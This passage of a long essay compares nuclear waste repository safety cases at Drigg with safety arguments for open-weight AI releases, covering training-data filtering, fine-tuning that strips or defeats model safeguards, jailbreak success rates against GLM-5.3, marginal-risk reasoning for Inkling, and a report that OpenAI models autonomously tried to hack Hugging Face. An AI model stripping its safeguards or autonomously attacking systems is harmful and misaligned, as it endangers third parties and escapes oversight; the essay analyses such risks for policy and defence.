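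A developer could still divide the work in a similar way, using measured frequencies for accidents and what-if cases for deliberate misuse. That would be enough to approve the release of a model that could do little harm even in skilled hands. For a model that could do serious harm once its safeguards were removed, the what-if case would establish the danger but would not provide a probability to weigh against the benefits of release.

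## Limiting what goes in at a shallow repository and in filtered training data

The operator of the UK's Low Level Waste Repository expects the sea to destroy it. Its safety case therefore has to show that people will be safe while the site collapses onto the beach. The operator achieves this mainly by limiting what goes into the repository. An AI developer can do something similar by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

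### A site that will wash away

The repository is near Drigg, on the coast of Cumbria in north-west England, and has taken low-level waste since 1959. Most of the waste is lightly contaminated metal, rubble, soil, plastic and paper. Low-level waste makes up about 95% of the volume of Britain's radioactive waste and much less than 1% of the radioactivity, according to the operator's summary, Nuclear Waste Services' *LLW Repository 2026 Environmental Safety Case Submission* (2026). Until 1995 workers tipped waste loose into trenches dug mostly in clay. Since 1988 they have also packed it into steel containers, filled the gaps with cement grout and stacked the containers in concrete vaults.

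The operator submitted the new safety case to the Environment Agency in May 2026 and expects the review to take several years. It plans to accept waste until about 2135, cover the whole site with a thick cap and control access for another hundred years. The cap includes a plastic membrane that should last at least 500 years and a layer of clay that should last for thousands.

The nearest vault is about 350 metres from the shore. Nuclear Waste Services' *Safety Functions* (2026) describes coastal erosion as inevitable, though its timing depends on how fast the sea rises and how severe the storms are. In the main calculation, erosion reaches the vaults in 1,250 years and takes another 2,000 years to destroy the site. It could start in as little as 750 years, and the operator expects the last of the waste to be gone within 3,750 years. The safety case assumes that nobody builds a sea wall, because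 engineers could not guarantee one for that long and the site has to be safe without maintenance.

As in a deep repository, the waste becomes less radioactive with time. The radioactivity in the vaults will fall by 62% in the century after disposal ends, and by 2500 less than a tenth of the site's total will be left. (*Safety Functions* gives a smaller reduction, a factor of six over 1,000 years.) After that the decline is very slow, because the remaining isotopes are long-lived, so the radioactivity will be about the same whether the sea arrives early or late.

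People may reach the waste before the sea does. SEPA, the Scottish regulator, and its counterparts in the rest of the UK jointly issued the rules for shallow sites in *Near Surface Disposal Facilities on Land for Solid Radioactive Waste* (2009). *Development of Stylised Inadvertent Intrusion Scenarios for a Purpose-built Near-surface Disposal Site* (Oatway, Anderson and Mobbs, 2012) explains that this guidance treats accidental intrusion as inevitable, although nobody can predict when or how it will happen. Operators must therefore explore it through what-if scenarios based on present and past human activities.

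The regulators judge these scenarios by dose alone, regardless of probability. The Health Protection Agency's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* explains that the likelihood of intrusion is highly uncertain and the doses could be relatively high. The guidance level is about 3 millisieverts a year for exposure lasting years and about 20 for brief exposure. For comparison, people in the UK receive about 2.35 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Revised guidance was due in 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulation of solid radioactive waste disposal facilities*.

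| Situation | Highest assessed dose in a year (millisieverts) | Guidance level |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling into the waste or similar short work | 1.1 | 20 |
| Living or farming on land contaminated by earlier digging | 2.1 | 3 |
| Living in a house whose basement cuts into the cap | 1.3 | 3 |
| Scavenging from the eroding site | 1.8 | 3 |
| Regular visits to the beach while the vaults erode | 0.011 | 0.02 |
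| Regular visits to the beach while the trenches erode | 0.022 | 0.02 |

The level for beach users is much lower because the operator expects people to be on the beach when the waste reaches it. This level corresponds to a one-in-a-million annual risk of fatal cancer or a serious inherited defect.

The dose in the last row is slightly above the guidance level, but this is not a breach because the level is not a strict limit. The dose is only about 1% of natural background radiation. It comes from sand containing thorium-232, which has a half-life of 14 billion years. Earlier operators put the sand in the trenches under looser standards, and a limit on new waste cannot protect people from waste that is already there. Nuclear Waste Services considered digging the trench waste out but decided against it because the work would be expensive and expose staff to radiation, and the waste would probably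 have to go back to the same repository or a similar one.

### From an assumed failure to a limit

Nuclear Waste Services' *Implementation* (2026) explains how the operator turns an assumed failure into a rule for its customers. It chooses a way in which people could come into contact with the waste, such as working on the beach during erosion. For each isotope, it calculates the highest yearly dose that one unit of that isotope would cause. The capacity for the isotope is then

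capacity = permitted dose ÷ dose per unit

This is the amount that would bring the dose exactly to the permitted level if the site contained nothing else. Real waste contains many isotopes, so the operator divides the amount of each by its capacity and adds the fractions:

I₁/L₁ + I₂/L₂ + I₃/L₃ + … ≤ 1

Here *I* is the amount of an isotope in the repository and *L* is the repository's capacity for that isotope. In the operator's invented example, the capacity for carbon-14 is 10 terabecquerels, so 2 terabecquerels use up 0.2 of the allowance. (A terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second.) Ruthenium-106 decays quickly and moves slowly through groundwater, so its capacity is 50,000 terabecquerels, and 100 terabecquerels use up only 0.002 of the allowance.

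The sum is usually conservative, since it adds the peak doses from all the isotopes even if they occur centuries apart. The operator also treats the guidance levels as firm limits when it sets capacities for future waste.

Based on the exposure of people who work on the coast during the erosion, the vaults have a capacity of 2.5 terabecquerels of thorium-232 or 140 terabecquerels of plutonium-239. Caesium-137 doesn't need its own limit because almost none will be left when the sea arrives, so it is grouped with minor isotopes that have a capacity of a million terabecquerels. A barrier that lasts a thousand years therefore helps justify accepting plenty of caesium, but does little to justify accepting more thorium.

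The low-level waste that the operator expects would use about 15% of this allowance. The operator also examined some intermediate-level waste, a more radioactive category that it might one day take. Accepting all the British intermediate-level waste it examined would bring the sum to more than 20, and the limit is 1, so only a small part of that waste could go to Cumbria.

The operator restricts individual long-lived metal items that do not corrode, even when the total is well within capacity, because one might attract someone's attention on the beach. It also calculated limits for the average concentration in a container, based on a scavenger who takes interesting things without knowing what they are. For these limits, it assumes that scavengers could arrive 300 years after disposal, well before its earliest date for erosion.

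International guidance takes the same approach. If intrusion could give local people more than 20 millisieverts a year, the IAEA's *Near Surface Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* advises operators to consider other options, such as burying the waste deeper or separating out the isotopes responsible. Below 1 millisievert a year, it says no further effort is needed to prevent intrusion or limit its effects.

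If a barrier is certain to be breached, safety has to depend on what is behind it. The barrier can still give the waste time to decay, and at Drigg the grout also dilutes the waste, but neither the delay nor the dilution can make an unsuitable inventory safe.

Inventory limits still depend partly on barriers. The proposed limit for carbon-14 in future waste is 14.5 terabecquerels, which is too low for all the low-level waste planned for the later vaults. The operator expects to raise this limit once it has stronger containers, which should release less of the carbon as gas. The limits also depend on the model of how the site will fail. Compared with the current permit, the new calculations tighten the strictest limit for 26 isotopes and loosen it for 11. The limit for plutonium-244 falls by a factor of 71,000 because the current permit groups it with minor isotopes. The operator can apply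 these corrections to future deliveries but can do little about waste already in the ground.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves most of that knowledge in place. A developer that filters the pretraining data tries to keep the model from learning dangerous information at all, so that someone who removes the refusals gains little.

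O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, some using the full data and others using filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The filter first used a list of terms to find documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. A small AI classifier could then examine those documents more closely and select which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

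The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand in the same study.

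Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 books, and an amateur would find it hard to collect that much relevant text. But it is only about 0.05% of the amount used to pretrain the models. A government or a large company could train the models on more, and the test does not show whether they would still resist.

The filter failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered model still understood ordinary biology and could reason about a text, so it could answer questions from a relevant passage. Anyone who connects the model to a search engine can supply such passages automatically. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

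Other tests have also found that filtering helps, though by varying amounts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic report that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about such weapons, without significantly harming its other abilities. That reduction is useful, but most of the advantage remained.

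In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest filtered model was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

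This trend is encouraging, because one worry about filtering is that bigger models could work out the missing parts from what is left. But the largest model had under two billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Removing a broad subject like medicine may also be easier than removing a few dangerous parts of a subject.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a larger but less informative example. The company removed hazardous biological content from its pretraining data, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o. In the worst-case test before release, OpenAI's researchers gave the model web browsing and specialised training, and its biology scores came close to those of o3. The test did not include an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so it did not measure how much the filter helped. The result does show that a filtered model can score well once a skilled team supplies both training and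 information.

### Safeguards added after training

Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training, so a developer that discovers a problem in a finished model has to retrain it from scratch or protect it some other way. The developer can train the model to refuse requests, or try to remove its knowledge of a subject. It can also use tamper-resistant training, which simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks stop working.

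Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that safeguards built with this last method survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while earlier ones had often failed after a few dozen. Qi, Wei and colleagues then examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack setup could defeat the protection. The original tests had measured resistance only to particular attacks.

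The same criticism could apply to filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues also tested a limited number of attacks. But there is reason to expect filtering to be more durable. A safeguard added after training usually makes dangerous knowledge harder to reach but leaves much of it in the weights, so an attacker only has to find a way to it. Even with a better technique, someone attacking a well-filtered model has to obtain text containing the knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model.

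The trenches at Drigg are a fair comparison for a finished model that contains knowledge its developer wishes it had left out. The operator is now putting a better cap over them, but the thorium will stay in the trenches. Retraining a model is at least possible and may be worth the money, but only before release.

### How copies fail together

Having many containers makes a repository much safer. If each of the 6,000 canisters in the planned Swedish repository has a 1% chance of failing early, independently of the rest, about 60 will fail, very probably between 40 and 80. The chance that all of them fail is practically zero.

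Now suppose 6,000 copies of a model all have the same safeguard, and there is a 1% chance that somebody finds and publishes a method that defeats it. The expected number of failures is again 60, but either all the copies fail this way or none do. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and more copies give no protection against it.

The 1% is also optimistic for a popular model, because many people may be looking for such a method and only one of them has to find and publish it. If a hundred groups work separately and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

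Drigg has a common cause of failure too, since the sea will eventually reach every container. But that will take about 2,000 years, and the beach will receive only a small part of the waste at any time, so the operator spreads the most hazardous waste across the vaults. If it ever accepts intermediate-level waste, it proposes to divide the vaults into five strips parallel to the coast, each less than 40 metres wide, and give each strip its own share of the allowance. Nothing comparable slows the spread of a file, and within days a published method can reach everyone who has a copy.

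The barriers at Drigg are not fully independent either. Nuclear Waste Services wants several kinds of protection so that safety does not depend too heavily on any one, but it lists the final cap as a protection for four routes by which radioactivity could reach people: groundwater, gas, direct radiation and human intrusion. A serious fault in the cap would weaken protection on all four at once. The operator describes only one measure, control over which waste the site accepts, as covering every route.

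Layers of protection in a model can also fail together. Two kinds of refusal training may well do so, because the same fine-tuning can undo both. Refusal training combines better with data filtering, because removing the refusals does not restore the knowledge that was filtered out.

Even this pair can fail for everyone at once, because one team can retrain a filtered model and publish the result. Somebody therefore has to do the 300 million tokens of training in *Deep Ignorance* only once. A developer should compare that amount of training with the resources of the most capable person likely to publish a retrained model, rather than those of the average user.

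### Knowledge that cannot be measured or kept out

Filtering is most promising where the danger comes from specialised facts that few legitimate users need. Some knowledge about biological weapons fits this description, which is probably why so much of the research concerns biology. Filtering is much less suited to hacking, because finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, working out what it does and noticing where it could go wrong, and a good programmer does the same when fixing it. A developer could remove instructions for known attacks from the training data, but a model that was excellent at ordinary programming could probably still find new flaws.

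OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss support this. The model failed mostly because of general mistakes, so a model that was better at long tasks would also have been better at hacking. To keep hacking ability out, a developer might have to give up much of what makes the model useful to programmers, including those who defend software. The operator at Drigg has an easier choice, because it can turn away thorium and still take the concrete and steel that make up most of its waste.

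Developers also have no unit like the terabecquerel for measuring dangerous knowledge in training data. The sum of fractions works because doses add up. If one delivery would cause a dose of 2 microsieverts and another 3, the two together would cause 5. Knowledge doesn't add up this way, because two documents may each be harmless but dangerous when combined, and the tenth copy of a dangerous document may add almost nothing to the first. A developer can count the documents its filter removed, but it can't calculate how many the filter can safely miss, so it has to train the model and test it.

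Finally, nobody is likely to add thorium to the vaults after they close, so the operator's calculation covers everything that will ever be in the repository. Users can add knowledge to a model whenever they like, so what they can do depends on what is available elsewhere as well as on the weights, and a developer's filter covers only the weights.

How much protection the filter gives therefore depends on how hard the missing information is to find. If a single search turns up a clear explanation, a filtered model with a browser is hardly safer than an unfiltered one. If the information is scarce, or scattered among sources that a novice couldn't tell from unreliable ones, the filter may stop many of the people a developer worries about. This protection can weaken even if the model doesn't change, because one person can collect the scattered material and put it online.

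## The release of Inkling and the argument from marginal risk

When Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, its main safety argument was that people could already download open-weight models at least as dangerous, and that the release was therefore unlikely to add material risk. A repository operator cannot argue this way, because no regulator would accept a leaking repository on the grounds that another one also leaks.

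The argument from marginal risk is stronger for models than for waste repositories, because one model can substitute for another. Its weakness is that many releases that each add very little risk can together add a lot.

### How Thinking Machines tested the model

Inkling works with text, images and sound. It has 975 billion parameters, and even a compressed copy needs four of Nvidia's large B300 chips, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). It was weaker than the best open models of the time. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 63.8% against 82.7% for GLM-5.2, and on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro it scored 54.3% against 62.1%. It is much easier to show that releasing a model adds no risk when stronger open models are already available.

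Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three rounds of safety tests. In the first, company staff tested what Inkling knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also made harmful requests, some in tasks where the model used tools. Another set of prompts paired harmful requests with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and sound. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models.

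For the second round, four outside organisations had early access to the model:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged by the company's own rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

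Thinking Machines says the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. It also says that where they tested safeguards, they found none meaningfully weaker than those in existing open models. This comparison matters little for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. The argument therefore depends mostly on FAR.AI's work, which the company summarises in one sentence together with that of the other three testers.

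In the third round, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. This was a milder attack than OpenAI's on gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines describes training the models only to comply, not to improve their skills in biology or hacking. The study is therefore better evidence of Inkling's existing abilities than of those a skilled team could add through training.

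The company is fairly open about the limits of its finding. It calls safety testing an imperfect proxy for real-world ability and admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests made indirectly or through role-play. It does not think a model is safe to release merely because others are more dangerous, so it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, and handling of images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, and has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards openness.

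Outsiders also cannot check the conclusion. The model card gives Inkling's scores on refusal tests (78.0% on an adversarial one, against 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro) but none for biological weapons or hacking. The company also does not specify how large an increase it would have considered material. The conclusion is still plausible, because stronger open models were already available.

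### Risk with the release minus risk without it

Marginal risk can be written as a difference between two totals. If *R(S)* is the total risk when people have access to a set of models *S*, then for a model *m*

marginal risk of m = R(S with m) − R(S without m)

The marginal risk of releasing *m* depends as much on the other models in *S* as on *m* itself. It can be negative if *m* helps defenders more than attackers.

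*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a method for assessing open models. The method examines how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Thinking Machines' public account of Inkling mostly covers the fourth step, evidence of the added risk.

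Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly not shown how much risk open models added. Their finding was about the evidence in early 2024, when models were far weaker, and they expected the risk itself to change as models and defences developed.

In July of that year NTIA (2024), the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. In its analysis, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights already released. The last condition matters in practice because a restriction works best on models that have not been released yet. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for openness.

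Thinking Machines relies on the comparison with weights already released. Under NTIA's definition, that comparison is enough to show that a risk is not marginal, because a marginal risk must meet all three conditions. But NTIA added that distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist is unwise. The agency used marginal risk to decide whether rules aimed at open models would do any good, not whether a developer should publish a model.

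### When a stronger model appears

Suppose the total risk is 10, in invented units, before anyone publishes model A and 11 afterwards. A year later another developer publishes a stronger model, B, and the total rises to 15. It would be 15 even if nobody had published A, because anyone who would have used A to do harm can do more with B.

| Time | Total risk | Total risk if A did not exist | Marginal risk of A |
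|---|---|---|---|
| Before either release | 10 | 10 | None yet |
| After A | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| A year later, after B | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A now adds no marginal risk, although its file has not changed and the total risk has risen by half. A canister of buried waste, by contrast, gives the people above it the same dose however much waste is buried elsewhere, and the uranium ore used as the benchmark for spent fuel does not change either.

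If a third model, C, is then released and is exactly as dangerous as B, the total stays at 15, so C's developer can correctly report a marginal risk of zero. Removing any one of the three models would now leave the total at 15, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Removing all three would bring the total back to 10, so together they add five units of risk.

Something like B's arrival happened the day after Inkling came out, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the hacking test ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Any hacking risk that Inkling had added probably shrank within weeks.

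A newer model reduces an older model's marginal risk to zero only if it can fully replace the older one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so few people can run it on their own machines. Inkling-Small has about a tenth as many. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) shows it scoring about as well as Inkling on many tests, and a compressed copy runs on a single B300 chip. Someone with only one B300 cannot simply switch to Kimi K3. A newer model may also know less about biology, or have safeguards that take longer to remove.

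Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small on 30 July and again concluded that the release added no material risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available, which by then included Inkling.

### Ten releases of 5% each

Cumulative risk is the total risk after many releases. If ten releases each raise the total by 5%, it grows by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), from 10 to about 16.3 in the units used above. Yet each developer, including the tenth, can truthfully say that its release added only 5%.

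The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the objection that small marginal risks can compound into a large risk even if every release looks acceptable by itself.

The 63% figure assumes that each model is a little more dangerous than everything before it. If all ten were equally dangerous, the first would raise the total by 5% and the other nine would add nothing. Recent open models look closer to the first case. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in July, and GLM-5.3 had passed both by the autumn, according to its developer's measurements. Benchmark scores don't measure risk, but each of these models made it easier to justify releasing the next.

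One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The choice can determine whether a model may be released. Suppose a developer may publish only if the total risk is no more than 25% above the baseline. With the baseline fixed at 10, the fifth release breaks the rule because it brings the total to 12.8. If the baseline rises with every release, none of the ten releases breaks it.

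The operator at Drigg follows the same principle as the fixed baseline when it counts every delivery of waste against one allowance for the whole site. It can do so because it controls what enters the site. No single body controls the release of open models, so a shared allowance would require competing companies in several countries to agree. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sensibly recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds for release, but each developer would be doing this alone.

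A fixed baseline also requires the fifth developer to hold back because of what the first four did, which leaves the total at 12.2. The fifth developer may reasonably ask why it should be the one to hold back. The best answer is that the total will keep rising unless somebody is refused, and that the developer knew the limit in advance.

### How the least careful developer sets the baseline

When developers judge their models against those already available, the most permissive developer has the most influence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, generally considers marginal risk a sensible approach. But it reports that some companies' policies now let them weaken their own protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company can defend this by arguing that if its own protections were stricter, people who want to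 do harm would just use the competitor's model. If every company does this, protections across the industry fall to the level of the weakest.

No common standard prevents this for open models. As *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can release a model with minimal evaluation that another would consider too dangerous to open. Kimi K3's safeguards, for instance, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. A rival with a similar model could now argue that its own safeguards make no difference.

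The same reasoning weakens the case for filtering training data. If several open models already contain dangerous biological knowledge, filtering one more model hardly changes what people can find out, so a developer that considers only marginal risk has little reason to do it. Yet if all developers filtered, only old models would have that knowledge, and each year they would fall further behind new models in their other capabilities.

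*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept as an excuse for unacceptable risks. Its example is a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be unacceptable even if other careless laboratories existed. An example in the discussion below the post has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers it is still 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is just 3.2 percentage points, although its own project is 80% likely to end in disaster. A developer's marginal risk can therefore shrink as the overall risk grows.

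The usual reply is that withholding the weights would be futile. This argument is strongest when equally capable models have already been released, as they had been in Inkling's case. Withholding Inkling's weights would have hindered attackers very little, while depriving honest users of a model they could adapt to their own needs.

The reply is much weaker when a developer says that somebody else *will* soon publish something similar. That is a forecast, and other developers may be making the same forecast about that developer. Even if the forecast is right, waiting gains the months until the rival's release and leaves the developer free to decide later.

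### Models that help to train later models

The example with A and B assumed that B would have been released at the same time without A. This is often not quite true, because developers use existing open models to make new ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Any estimate of Kimi K2.5's marginal risk based only on its own abilities therefore left out its contribution to Inkling.

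The omission can be large. Suppose B would have appeared three months later without A. In the first year, A adds one unit of risk. For the next three months, the total is 15 units instead of 10, which adds 1.25 unit-years. A's full contribution is then 2.25 unit-years, more than twice the one unit-year estimated from A alone.

The effect on Inkling was probably modest. Thinking Machines trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Raschka writes in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* that the company used data from other models to start the later stages of training, and that most of the computing in those stages went into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The company could also have used a different open model as the teacher. This makes it hard to hold Kimi K2.5 responsible for much of Inkling, but open models as a whole make new ones cheaper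 to build.

### What defenders gain

Open models also help people who protect others, which can lower the total risk. These defenders can adapt the models and run them on their own machines, without sending confidential data to another company. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into a set of models that check whether content breaks a given policy.

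The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, which took considerable effort.

These benefits must be judged by the same test as the risks, and NTIA applies its three conditions to both. If Inkling gave attackers nothing new because GLM-5.2 was already available, it also gave most defenders little that was new. Its distinct advantages are more likely to be its permissive licence, its handling of sound and images, and the competition it brings to a market with few strong suppliers. These are good reasons to publish a model if it adds no material risk, but they would be weaker if it did.

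Stronger open models could help defenders more, but only if defenders act faster than attackers. A company that scans its software with a new model and repairs the flaws it finds is safer than before, while a company without the staff to do this has the same defences against better-equipped attackers.

### Whether old models fall out of use

The argument that B makes A irrelevant would be more convincing with evidence that people who do harm switch to newer models. There seems to be no good public data on this. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded weights, and criminals rarely disclose which model they used.

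Download counts are a poor measure of whether newer models replace older ones. *Beyond the Binary* reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so new models evidently spread fast. But the other five were older or less advanced, which suggests that people do not simply abandon everything else when a better model comes out. Old models also remain easy to find. Somebody has already set up an independent mirror of *Inkling* on Hugging Face, which could keep the model available if the original page disappeared.

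Whether people switch to a stronger model probably depends on the task. A hacker looking for unknown flaws has good reason to switch, because a stronger model finds more of them. A fraudster who needs fluent messages may be content with a years-old model that runs on an ordinary computer and has no safeguards left.

However, the continued use of an old model does not prove that it still adds marginal risk. If the fraudster could replace the model within an afternoon, deleting every copy would prevent little fraud. To find out whether an old model still adds risk, researchers would have to determine what its users could do without it on the hardware they have.

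### The file and its contents

A file's marginal risk depends on which other files are available. The danger of its contents is what people could do with it if it were the only one. In the example, A's contents carry one unit of danger, because A alone raises the total from 10 to 11, and B's carry five. When B came out, the marginal risk of A's file fell to zero, but the danger of its contents remained at one, because nobody was better protected against what people could do with A.

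Only better defences reduce that danger. In computer security, defences can improve quickly, and fixing a flaw also protects against models not yet released.

Biological defenses such as vaccines, disease surveillance and screening of synthetic DNA orders are slower, taking years to develop and spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against harm from AI. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the arrival of a second such model means an attacker no longer needs the first, but it does not make anyone safer.

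The speed of defence also determines how much small additions compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that one release a year adds 5% to the total risk and defenders then cut the total by 5%. After ten years, the risk is about 2% lower than at the start (1.05 × 0.95, compounded ten times). If defenders cut only 1% a year, it is 47% higher. A finding of "no material added risk" should therefore probably carry less weight in biology than in hacking, because increases in biological risk are likely to last, while the baseline in hacking may come down again before the next release.

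Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes, and it favours widening access in stages. A delay of a few months is likely to help more against hacking than against biological misuse, where defences take longer to build. The marginal risk of the withheld model would also fall if a rival published an equally dangerous one in the meantime, but people would then be in more danger than before.

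## The staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. Repository operators also work in stages and leave the irreversible step until last, but the process takes them decades.

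### From partners to the public

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which has the same base model |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and opens it to security partners and to subscribers of its coding service |
| By 18 August | Customers can use GLM-5.3 through an API, a connection to Z.ai's servers |
| By 27 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash |
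| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |

The last date comes from *GLM-5.3*, by the German site KIberblick. A different *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company Noze, gives 25 August, perhaps because the files were online before Z.ai announced them.

Z.ai planned for selected security partners to evaluate the model first, in controlled settings, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in *GLM-5.3* that subscribers to the coding service had access on launch day. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So Z.ai withheld only the weights for those two weeks. Subscribers had to send their requests to its servers, where the company could still block them.

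Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modify or use the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

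Z.ai has published little about the results of its safety evaluation. The Chinese site ITHome, in *GLM-5.3*, quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights. The model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, lists benchmark scores but not what the evaluation found or what Z.ai changed because of it.

In later tests by outside researchers, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights closed, so they have an interest in this result. Still, if Z.ai strengthened the refusals in August, it did not do so enough to stop these techniques. A skilled attacker would remove the refusals anyway, but weak refusals also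 allow misuse by people who do not know how to fine-tune a model.

In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

Reactions to the launch depended partly on what people had to sell or defend. Guillermo Rauch, whose company Vercel hosts websites, expected GLM-5.3's low price to be a boon for defenders. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, expected the release to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both could be right, and Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders benefit.

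### A threshold that depends on the society

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which assesses an open release along four dimensions:

| Dimension | What a developer considers |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight |
| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, accidents and flaws in the model |
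| Enabling capability (C) | What a well-resourced user could get out of the weights through fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well a society can withstand harm and recover from it |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk the release creates, and the fourth how much of it a society can absorb. Schematically, a release crosses the threshold when

risk created by E, T and C together > risk that R can absorb

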